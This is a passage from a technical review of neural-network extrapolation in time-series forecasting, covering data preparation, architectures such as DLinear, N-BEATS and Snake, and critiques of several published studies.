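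Logarithms require positive values, and reversing them magnifies errors: an error of 0.1 on the log scale becomes an error of about 10% in the forecast, however large the forecast is. A network trained with squared error on logarithms predicts the average logarithm, and converting this back gives a value below the average outcome. If the outcome's logarithm is normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average outcome is 13% higher than the converted forecast.

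### Rescaling each input window

Many forecasting networks subtract the mean of the whole training set and divide by its standard deviation. This changes the units, but if a series later grows beyond its training range, the rescaled values do too. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (Krupakar and Kandappan, 2025) describes models that instead rescale each input window by its own mean and standard deviation. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) also reverses this rescaling at the output, as do the pretrained models described earlier. Layer normalisation, by contrast, discards the scale inside the network and does not restore it.

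With RevIN, multiplying an input window by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes the forecast in the same way. Every window from a rising straight line is identical after rescaling. A network that has learned the next value for one such window can therefore follow the line indefinitely, even if it uses tanh units.

Rescaling removes a window's level and spread but keeps its shape. For three consecutive rising values, the shape depends only on the ratio of the second change to the first. On the S-curve up to t = 0, this ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.5. The next four ratios are 1.0, 0.65, 0.48 and 0.41, so the future windows still have shapes outside the training range.

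Other series could supply the missing shapes. If the training data include complete S-curves with the same growth rate and different ceilings, the ratio shows how close each curve is to its ceiling. But the ratio is hard to measure early in the curve. At t = −4, the first of the two changes is only 0.42. If each observation has noise of standard deviation 0.1, that change has an error of about 0.14.

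Rescaling can also cause trouble once a series has flattened. Most of the variation in a short window may then be noise, and dividing by the window's small standard deviation makes that noise look as large as a real rise. The network can no longer use the size of a movement to distinguish a real change from noise.

### Which preparation suits a network?

The choice between differencing and detrending depends on whether the effects of shocks are permanent. A trend-stationary series fluctuates around a fixed trend, so an unusually high value has no lasting effect. In a difference-stationary series, such as a random walk with drift, every shock permanently shifts the level.

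Differencing a trend-stationary series wastes information. Suppose a forecaster has 101 observations of a straight line with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and wants to predict the line's value 100 steps after the last observation. Extending a fitted line gives a typical error of 0.52σ. Starting from the last observation and adding the average difference at each step gives 2.2σ, because the noise in that observation affects both the starting point and the estimated slope.

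Detrending a difference-stationary series causes a different problem. Least squares makes the residuals average zero inside the training window, so a network trained on them may predict a return to the fitted line. The series has no tendency to return, and after 100 random steps of standard deviation 1, its last value is typically 3.7 away from the line.

Statistical tests often cannot distinguish the two kinds of series. Qi and Zhang (2008), in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, therefore tested which preparation works best when the kind of trend is unknown. They compared four strategies:

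- training on the raw past values
- using the time index, which was the network's only input despite the paper's label "raw data with time index"
- subtracting a fitted straight line
- differencing

They generated 100 series from each of eight simulated processes. Each series had 250 values, with the first 200 used for training, the next 25 for choosing a network and the last 25 for testing. The networks had one hidden layer of one to five sigmoid units, and those that used past values took one to five of them as inputs.

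| Simulated trend | Lowest test error | Comparison with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, deterministic | Detrending | Significantly better than differencing |
| Linear, stochastic | Differencing | Mostly not significant against detrending or raw data |
| Two slowly mean-reverting processes | Differencing | Mostly not significant against detrending or raw data |
| Nonlinear, deterministic | Differencing | Significantly better than all the others |
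| Nonlinear, stochastic | Differencing | Mostly not significant against detrending or raw data |
| Deterministic, with a break | Detrending | Not significant against differencing |
| Stochastic, with a break | Differencing | Not significant against detrending |

The time index came last on six of the eight processes and third on the other two. On the series with breaks, training on raw data gave average errors almost 20% larger than differencing or detrending. Differencing also gave the lowest errors on the two slowly mean-reverting processes (autoregressive coefficients of 0.99 and 0.97), although in theory they don't need it.

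Qi and Zhang then used the logarithm of US real gross national product, with 219 quarterly values from 1947 to 2001. Differencing a logarithm gives a growth rate, so this test combined two of the transformations. They tested on the last 25 quarters and also reported results for horizons of two and four years. Compared with raw data, differencing reduced the root mean square error by 22–25% and the mean absolute error by 10–21%. Raw data gave the second-best results, followed by the time index and then detrending.

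Differencing probably did well because it needs no formula for the trend. A sigmoid network's output flattens when a series rises beyond its training range, but the differences between successive values may stay within their own training range. Subtracting a straight line also keeps values in range, but only if the trend is straight. Qi and Zhang suggest that this is why detrending did poorly on the nonlinear deterministic trend.

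They conclude that differencing is always the best approach for neural networks, whether or not shocks are permanent. But in their own tests, detrending did significantly better on the linear deterministic trend, and many of the other differences were not significant. They also acknowledge that they tested simple processes and only one real series.

### Seasonal patterns

A series with both a trend and a yearly cycle is harder for a network to predict than a pure cycle, because the trend moves each year's cycle to a new level. Deseasonalising removes the typical effect of each month or quarter before training and restores it afterwards.

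Zhang and Qi (2005) found that networks trained on raw data, both simulated and real, captured neither trends nor seasonal patterns well. Detrending or deseasonalising alone greatly reduced errors, and doing both worked best. *Time series forecasting using neural networks* (1999) examined 68 monthly series from a forecasting competition and found that networks were significantly more accurate on the seasonal ones when trained on deseasonalised data.

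Deseasonalising assumes that the seasonal pattern stays the same. If a seasonal peak grows in proportion to the series, subtracting a fixed amount for each month leaves part of the peak behind. Dividing by a monthly factor or taking logarithms first can solve this, but neither helps if the peak moves to another month.

### Networks that separate trend from seasonality

Some forecasting models separate the trend from the rest of the series themselves. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced DLinear, which estimates a trend with a moving average and treats the rest as a seasonal remainder. A separate linear layer forecasts each part, and the model adds the two forecasts. DLinear has no activation functions, so nothing forces its forecasts to level off.

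Near the end of the window, a centred moving average needs values from beyond it. *EMForecaster* (2025) describes how DLinear fills this gap by repeating the last value, which makes the trend estimate too flat at the end. If the average uses 12 values on each side and the series is a straight line, the estimated slope at the last observation is only 52% of the true slope.

DLinear can still continue the line correctly because the remainder contains whatever the trend estimate misses. A moving average is a weighted sum of the inputs, so DLinear can represent the same forecasts as a single linear layer. The separation can only affect which of these forecasts training finds. Zeng and colleagues found that the two models had almost identical errors on electricity and traffic data. On exchange rates 720 days ahead, however, DLinear's mean squared error was 0.643, compared with 0.964 for the single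 layer.

The same team's NLinear subtracts each input window's last value from the whole window, applies a linear layer and adds the value back. This works well after a lasting change of level, but any noise in the last value affects the whole forecast. NLinear did best on weekly influenza data, but it did worse than the other linear models on exchange rates over a 720-day horizon, with an error of 1.033.

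Predicting that the exchange rate would stay at its last value gave an error of 0.823, while the best of the five transformers tested had an error of 1.195. Zeng and colleagues attribute the transformers' poor results to wrongly predicted trends, possibly because the models had fitted sudden random changes in the training data.

N-BEATS (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) is a nonlinear alternative built from blocks, each containing a four-layer ReLU network. Each block produces a forecast and a reconstruction of its input. The model subtracts the reconstruction from the block's input and passes the remainder to the next block, then adds up all the blocks' forecasts.

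In the interpretable version, the first blocks can only produce a polynomial trend over the forecast horizon,

θ₀ + θ₁τ + θ₂τ² + … + θ_pτ^p,

where τ runs from 0 to just below 1 and the degree p is small, such as 2 or 3. The ReLU network calculates the coefficients θ from the input window. Later blocks produce a seasonal pattern from sines and cosines.

Forecasting with a cubic assumes a smooth trend but doesn't determine its direction. A cubic can rise, level off or fall, depending on its coefficients, and the network must still set these for an unfamiliar window. Over a horizon of four steps, a cubic can pass through any four values, so it doesn't restrict the forecast.

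The trend formula also made little difference to accuracy. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, the generic version of N-BEATS, which has no trend or seasonal formulas, had an error of 0.797 relative to a simple benchmark, and the interpretable version had 0.798. The competition's winner had an error of 0.821. Each N-BEATS result combined 180 trained models, so it does not show how reliable a single network would be.

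### Forecasting prices a year ahead

*Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods, including N-BEATS, on prices with a downward trend. The study used daily Polish prices for 357 products, mainly phones and laptops, from January 2022 to March 2025. The researchers smoothed the prices with a 30-day average and tested forecasts at horizons from one day to one year.

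The table shows average percentage errors for models trained to forecast 365 days. N-HiTS is related to N-BEATS and works at several time resolutions. TFT and PatchTST are transformers, and TCN is a convolutional network.

| Method | First day | Last day | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.7 | 13 | 8.5 |
| Theta | 0.7 | 28 | 14.9 |
| Last price repeated | 0.7 | 30 | 17.5 |
| TFT | 0.7 | 30 | 17.5 |
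| N-HiTS | 1.4 | 30 | 17.6 |
| PatchTST | 1.6 | 30 | 17.9 |
| LSTM | 19.9 | 50 | 37.2 |
| TCN | 20.0 | 50 | 37.3 |

The LSTM and TCN forecasts were either flat or moved far from the falling prices. The TFT forecast was almost certainly flat too, because its root mean square error over the year matched, to four decimal places, the error from repeating the last price. PatchTST used RevIN at this horizon and still did no better than a flat forecast, so restoring a window's level and scale did not ensure that the model continued the window's trend.

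Buczyński and colleagues attribute the LSTM and TCN failures to fitting short-term noise and having no separate trend component. But both models were off by about 20% on the first day, while repeating the last price was off by only 0.7%, so much of their error came from starting at the wrong level. Subtracting the last price from the data and adding it back to the forecasts might have corrected this, but the team did not test it. The team also blames accumulated recursive errors for some of the divergence, although all its neural networks predicted the whole horizon at once.

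The explanation for N-BEATS's success is also doubtful. The team credits its step-by-step removal of trend and seasonality, but the configuration listed for 365 days had no trend formula and only one block, so no later block could model what the first left unexplained. A fairly ordinary ReLU network therefore produced the best forecasts.

That result may also be fragile. N-BEATS had an average error of 26.5% at this horizon across the settings that the team tried during tuning, although those tests used earlier periods. The team says that the final test data began on 1 July 2024, but the prices end 273 days later, on 31 March 2025, which is too soon to test a full 365-day forecast. The products also lost value over the same months in the same market, so they are much less informative than 357 independent trends.

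### Where neural networks gain on classical methods

Despite their failures at long horizons, neural networks sometimes extrapolate better than classical methods. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) compared 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from forecasting competitions. The classical methods Theta and ETS, a form of exponential smoothing, were the most accurate for the first step ahead. For the last step, the neural network N-HiTS was the most accurate, and neural networks were generally more competitive than at the first.

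The last forecast step was only 12 months or four quarters ahead, one full seasonal cycle. In the price benchmark, N-HiTS had the lowest average error over 180 days, but over 365 days it was no better than repeating the last price. An advantage at the end of a short horizon may therefore disappear at a longer one.

The networks in ModelRadar also had more information than the classical methods. ModelRadar trained each network on all the series of the same frequency in a dataset, but fitted each classical model to one series at a time. A network could learn from other series what usually follows a rise or a seasonal peak, while a classical model had only its built-in assumptions and the history of one series.

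N-HiTS was the most accurate method on series that did not fluctuate around a constant level, and Theta was the most accurate on those that did. Cerqueira and colleagues also examined the 10% of series where repeating the value from the same season a year earlier gave the largest errors. On these, simple exponential smoothing had the lowest average error, even though it predicts the same value for every future step. N-HiTS did better in the worst cases among these series, so the choice between the two methods depends partly on how much an occasional very large error would matter.

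## Building the right shape into the network

Preparing the data can keep a network's inputs and outputs within the range it was trained on. A forecaster can instead change the network itself so that it can continue the kind of curve they expect.

### Letting a trend past a bounded layer

A network with a bounded layer cannot follow a trend indefinitely. The repair that Toller and colleagues recommend is a skip connection, which carries a signal around the bounded layer. In a time-index network, the simplest version adds a straight line to the output:

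f(t) = N(t) + αt.

Here N is the original network, and α is learned along with the other weights. Because N levels off, the forecast eventually becomes a straight line with slope α.

The data may not determine α. The function 10·tanh(0.1t), used earlier, stays within 0.09 of the line y = t between t = 0 and t = 3. Any mixture αt + (1 − α)·10·tanh(0.1t), with α between 0 and 1, fits the line at least as well over that range. At t = 100, these mixtures range from 10 to 100. A skip connection lets the network represent the right forecast, but training still has to find the right α. If the series levels off, the forecast error eventually grows without limit for any nonzero α.

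Toller and colleagues also suggest replacing the saturating activation with ReLU or a linear function. Gradients may then explode during training, becoming so large that the weight updates are useless. A third fix puts an inverse sigmoid, log(x/(1 − x)), after the bounded layer to undo its compression. This makes training harder and numerically unstable. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, the sigmoid of 18 rounds to exactly 1, and the inverse sigmoid of 1 is infinite. Of these fixes, the team tested only linear activations in their straight-line experiment.

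### An activation that rises and repeats

None of these repairs helps with a cycle. A network of sine units could continue one, but such networks are hard to train. Ziyin and colleagues point out that shifting a sine unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) add in *Complex Equation Learner* that when training adjusts a sine's frequency, the gradients from different observations often have opposite signs and cancel.

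A simple case shows how narrow the target is. Suppose a model sin(bt) has to learn the function sin t from observations between −T and T. For long windows, the mean squared error is approximately

1 − sin((1 − b)T) / ((1 − b)T).

This has a valley at the correct frequency, b = 1, which ends where |1 − b|·T is about 4.5. Gradient descent has to start within about 14% of the right frequency if the window covers ten cycles, and within about 7% if it covers twenty. A longer window therefore determines the frequency more precisely but makes it harder for gradient descent to find.

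Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation called Snake:

x + sin²(ax)/a.

Its slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function rises overall while its ripples repeat every π/a. The team found it much easier to train than a sine. On a standard image classification task, it performed about as well as ReLU.

They also proved what they call a universal extrapolation theorem. A Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function to within any chosen error at all times. Adding Snake at x to Snake at −x cancels the rise in each and leaves 2sin²(ax)/a, which is a pure wave plus a constant. Enough of these waves added together can approximate any such function, as in a Fourier series.

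Like the universal approximation theorem, this result guarantees only that suitable weights exist. The cancellation also has to be exact. If the two units have output weights of 1 and 0.99, a slope of 0.01 remains, and the forecast drifts by 1 every 100 time units.

### What Snake did with temperatures and share prices

Ziyin and colleagues tested Snake on average weekly temperatures from Minamitorishima, an island south of Tokyo. They used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained Snake's parameter *a* along with the weights. The Snake network continued the yearly cycle with the right period, while the ReLU and tanh networks neither fitted the data well nor extrapolated meaningfully.

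They also fitted Snake to the same 25 body temperature readings as the ReLU network that had predicted more than 39 °C. The Snake network's predictions stayed between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. Their average daily cycle peaked at about 4 pm and was lowest at about 4 am, as is usual for human body temperature, although there were no readings between midnight and 8 am. There was no test set, so the comparison is based on general knowledge about body temperature.

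On US share prices, the results were mixed. After training on daily values from 1995 to January 2020, Snake had a mean squared error of 0.0089 over the next four months, compared with 0.0113 for ReLU. But when the team extended the forecast to 2023, it showed a recession starting in May 2020 and lasting about a year and a half. Share prices rose strongly over that period. An activation that favours cycles can lead a network to forecast a cycle that does not occur.

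### The 2022 replication

Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) repeated the Snake experiments in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* and got much worse results. Their networks often raised *a* instead of learning the period. The ripple in Snake is at most 1/*a* high, so raising *a* makes each unit almost a straight line with fine ripples. These units can still fit the training data, but they don't repeat at the right interval.

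In a simpler test, a network with a single Snake unit had to learn a Snake curve with a = 1. The starting value of a was between 0.7 and 1.3. Most runs settled in a nearby local minimum instead of reaching a = 1.

Belcak and Wattenhofer then compared several methods on artificial periodic signals scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The training window covered five periods on each side of zero, and the test range extended to ten. The table shows mean squared errors outside the training window.

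| Method | Periodic signal | Periodic signal plus trend |
|---|---|---|
| Snake, a fixed | 0.375 | 0.441 |
| Snake, a trained | 0.391 | 0.498 |
| Sine activation | 0.209 | 0.338 |
| GRU | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Best search over periods | 0.046 | 0.006 |

The GRU had an easier task than the Snake networks because it predicted each value from the previous seven, so it could keep interpolating on a repeating signal.

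The search over periods trains a group of small networks, each with its own guess p for the period. Each network receives t mod p, the time since the start of the current cycle, along with a separate straight-line trend. The search keeps the networks with the lowest error on held-out points inside the training window, then tries new guesses between theirs. A wrong guess lines up mismatched parts of different cycles, which increases the error even inside the window.

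This search finds the period from the data, but only within a range set in advance. The researchers chose 0.5 to 1, the same range from which they drew the true periods, so no true period fell outside it. The window also contained ten full cycles, which is far more evidence about the pattern than there is in an S-curve before its only bend.

### Giving the network a sine and a cosine

A forecaster who already knows the period can supply it with a feature map such as t mod p, which transforms the input before the network receives it. In their sine experiment, Aguilar and colleagues replaced x with the pair (sin x, cos x) and kept the same kind of tanh network, training window and test range. They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which is for tables of data, and TimesFM, which received the sine and cosine as extra inputs.

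| Model | Error outside the window, original input | Error with sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The pair (sin x, cos x) gives the coordinates of a point on a circle. As x runs through the training window, from −π to π, the point travels once around the circle. Any later x lands on a part of the circle the training data already covered, so the network only has to interpolate. Linear regression on the same two inputs had no error, because the target, sin x, is the first input.

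Most transformations don't have this effect. Aguilar and colleagues also predicted the orbital periods of planets around other stars. They trained on planets less than half the Earth–Sun distance from their star and tested on more distant ones. Taking logarithms turns Kepler's third law, which relates period to distance, into a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A neural network had an error of 60.9% when trained on the logarithms and 79.0% when trained on the original values. As in the power-law experiment, the network still had to extrapolate after the data were converted to logarithms.

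The sine and cosine fail if the true function doesn't repeat. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880,

differs from it by less than 0.01 between −π and π. At 3π, the end of the test range, the polynomial has reached about 796 and the sine is back at 0. Measured against the polynomial, the forecasts made with sin x and cos x had an error of 99.8%. A sparse regression on powers of x was almost exact when the polynomial had generated the data, but its error was far above 9,999% when measured against the sine.

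A slightly wrong period also causes forecast errors. If the frequency is off by 10%, the forecast is half a cycle out of step after five cycles and predicts a peak where there should be a trough. In a test with several periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues found that such a frequency error raised the root mean square error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.258. With no feature map, the root mean square error was 0.554. Inside the training range, the network with the wrong frequency was slightly more accurate than the one with the right frequency, so testing there would not have revealed the mistake.

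Letting the network learn the frequencies did not solve this problem. In another experiment, sequence models had to predict a label that depended only on the position within a repeating cycle. With the exact sine and cosine as input, the average error at new positions was at most about 0.2%. Versions with trainable frequencies could represent the same solution, but training did not reliably find it. Such feature maps are therefore safest for cycles whose length is known independently, such as a day or a year.

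### Learning a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula as well as for the numbers in it. It combines operations such as addition, division, logarithms and sines, and prefers short formulas that fit the data. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, illustrate the benefit with a cooling object, whose temperature follows

T(t) = T_room + (T_start − T_room)·e^(−kt).

A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of data matched them closely, but its later predictions fell below room temperature. PySR, a program that evolves formulas by changing and recombining them, fitted the same data with a formula that stayed much closer to the true curve.

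Cooling is easier to extrapolate than an S-curve. An object cools at a rate proportional to its remaining difference from room temperature, so when the rate has halved, the object has covered half the distance to its plateau. The start of an S-curve gives hardly any such information about its ceiling.

An equation-learning network searches for a formula by gradient descent. Its units use different operations, such as squaring, multiplying or dividing, in place of one activation function. Training penalises large weights and removes connections that contribute little, until what remains can be read as a formula. Garmaev and colleagues explain why division makes training difficult. If a network tries to fit 1/x with 1/(x + a), observations on different sides of x = 0 and x = −a can push a in opposite directions. Their version allows complex weights during training, so a can move around this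 obstacle in the complex plane instead of through it.

The experiment covered ten formulas, with 128 training points between −2 and 2 and test points from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. The table gives mean squared errors outside the training range for four of the formulas, averaged over five runs.

| True formula | PySR | SINDy | Older equation-learning network | Complex-weight network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
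| Quadratic | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 | 130 | Below 0.00001 |
| Logarithm of a quadratic | Below 0.00001 | 1,700 | 750 | Below 0.00001 |
| Ratio of two straight lines | Below 0.00001 | 6.5 | 1,800 | Below 0.00001 |
| Ratio of two quadratics | 2.1 | 33 | 84 | Below 0.00001 |

SINDy failed on the last three because its list of terms lacked the right ones. PySR's result on the ratio of quadratics is more worrying for a forecaster, because its error inside the training range was only 0.00005. The complex-weight network succeeded on all ten formulas, but the data had no noise and the network's operations included those the formulas needed. Sines remained hard to learn for the reason given earlier, so a cycle of unknown length is a problem for this method too.

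A correct forecast doesn't prove that the formula is correct. *ERBench* gives the example of x² and x² + log x, which are almost impossible to tell apart at large x if the data are slightly noisy. Different formulas can also level off at the same value. In one problem reported in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), PySR returned a sum of two tanh terms, a method called TaylorGP returned the constant 2, and a third method returned 2 minus two fractions that shrink as the inputs grow. All three approach 2 for large inputs, although they differ near zero.

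The choice of operations matters most when a series levels off outside the data. According to *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery* (2026), earlier studies found that polynomial formulas can extrapolate poorly in this situation. Any non-constant polynomial eventually grows without bound. To find the S-curve, a program would need division, an exponential, and data that reach far enough into the bend to justify the longer formula.

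### Training on a known equation

A physics-informed network is useful when the forecaster already knows the equation. Its loss has two parts:

L = (average squared error on the data) + w·(average squared error in the equation).

For the S-curve, the second part would be the average of (f′(t) − f(t)(1 − f(t)/100))² over a set of chosen times. The forecaster needs no observations at those times, so some of them can fall after the training window. If the equation and the last value are correct, they determine the rest of the S-curve. But if the ceiling is unknown, the network has to estimate it from the early data, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier.

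In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) enforced each of three standard physics equations during training only from t = 0 to 0.5. They then measured the error between t = 0.8 and 1, relative to the size of the true solution.

| Equation | What it describes | Standard network | Improved network |
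|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | Separation of a mixture | 20% | 12% |
| Korteweg–de Vries | Shallow-water waves | 15% | 8% |
| Burgers | Simplified fluid flow | 9% | 6% |

Even with the exact equation, the standard networks were off by 9–20%, because they had not been trained to satisfy the equation at the later times. Errors tended to grow with time. The improved networks had more flexible activations in their last layer. The team also retrained that layer on 80 points between t = 0.5 and 0.8, choosing those where the network violated the equation most.

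Part of the improvement therefore came from enforcing the equation closer to the test period. The team also used the true solution between t = 0.5 and t = 0.8 to decide when to stop the initial training, which a forecaster could not do because that solution would still be unknown. Someone who trusts the equation could enforce it up to t = 1 and avoid extrapolating in time.

Similarly, *SPINN* (2025) trained a physics-informed network to simulate dark matter up to about t = 3. The network agreed well with a conventional simulation until t = 4 and then began to deviate.

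### Mixing networks of different depths

Dakhmouche and Gorji wanted a network that extrapolates better without requiring a known equation or period. They argued that a model needs parts with different structures, described by the differential equations the parts satisfy. They tested a weighted sum of smaller sigmoid networks with different numbers of layers. The table compares its mean squared error outside the training range with that of their standard network.

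| Target | Standard network | Mixed-depth network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The large improvement on the sine cannot last indefinitely, because each of the smaller networks eventually levels off, and so does their weighted sum. On the tanh, where levelling off is correct, the mixed-depth network's error was about four times the standard network's.

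On measurements from an electricity transformer, the benefit shrank as the forecast became longer. The mixed-depth network reduced the error by 23% (from 15.0 to 11.5) over the shortest of four extrapolation windows, but by only about 1% (from 12.18 to 12.04) over the longest, which was four times as long.

Dakhmouche and Gorji support their argument with a theorem, Proposition 1, about models whose parts all satisfy the same linear differential equation, whatever the weights. For example, every function A·sin t + B·cos t satisfies y″ + y = 0. According to the proposition, there is always a smooth function that fits the data almost exactly but is, at some point, as far as desired from everything the model can produce.

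The published proof contains an error. It starts from a function g₀ that is far from the model and adds a narrow bump at each data point to make g₀ fit the data. The bump at x_i should have height y_i − g₀(x_i). But the proof limits each height to ε/n, where ε is the total error allowed and n is the number of observations, and then treats the fit as if the bumps had their full height. If an observation is 0, g₀ is 5 at that point and ε/n is 0.01, the corrected function is still 4.99 there instead of 0.

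The conclusion is still true, and a different construction proves it. If a smooth function passes through all the observations, adding a tall bump in a gap between them doesn't affect the fit. The bump is zero outside the gap, and a solution of a linear equation of this kind cannot be zero over a whole interval unless it is zero everywhere, so the model cannot reproduce the bump. Making the bump taller increases the function's distance from the model without limit.

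Even when repaired, the proposition gives little support to the mixed-depth network. The differential equation that a sigmoid network satisfies changes with its weights, so neither network in the experiment meets the assumption of one shared equation. The bump can also lie inside the training window, so the result is not specifically about extrapolation. The case for mixing depths therefore rests on the experiments, which show a clear gain on some curves and a loss on another.

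### How much the forecaster has to know

Rocha and colleagues object that the known repairs work only because a person builds the right structure into the network. That person must supply the period for the sine and cosine features, or the equation for a physics-informed network. On this view, the forecaster has already solved the hard part of the problem, and the network only fills in the details.

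This is a fair description of several methods, but methods vary greatly in how much knowledge they need. The search by Belcak and Wattenhofer needed only a range of possible periods, and symbolic regression needs only a list of operations. Rocha and colleagues themselves describe a program-learning method, differentiable inductive logic programming, that learned a rule from the integers 0 to 6 and then applied it correctly to integers of any size. The rule came from the data, although the designers supplied the language for writing rules. The method by Aguilar and colleagues also uses data to select a feature map, by scoring candidates just beyond the training window.

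Choosing from data works only if the candidates include a suitable one and the data can identify it. Suppose a forecaster observes the S-curve from t = −6 to t = 0 and considers two families of S-shaped curves. One is the logistic family, which contains the true curve. The other is the Gompertz family, which forecasters also use for growth with a limit. The Gompertz curve

370·exp(−2e^(−0.27t))

stays within 0.8 of the true curve throughout the window. At t = 4, it predicts 188 instead of 98.2, and it eventually levels off at 370 instead of 100.

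With one observation per time unit and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best method would almost always choose correctly between these two curves. With noise of standard deviation 1, it would succeed only about 72% of the time. If the forecaster had left the logistic family off the list, no amount of data from the window could have led to the right ceiling except by coincidence, even if every remaining candidate had the right general shape.
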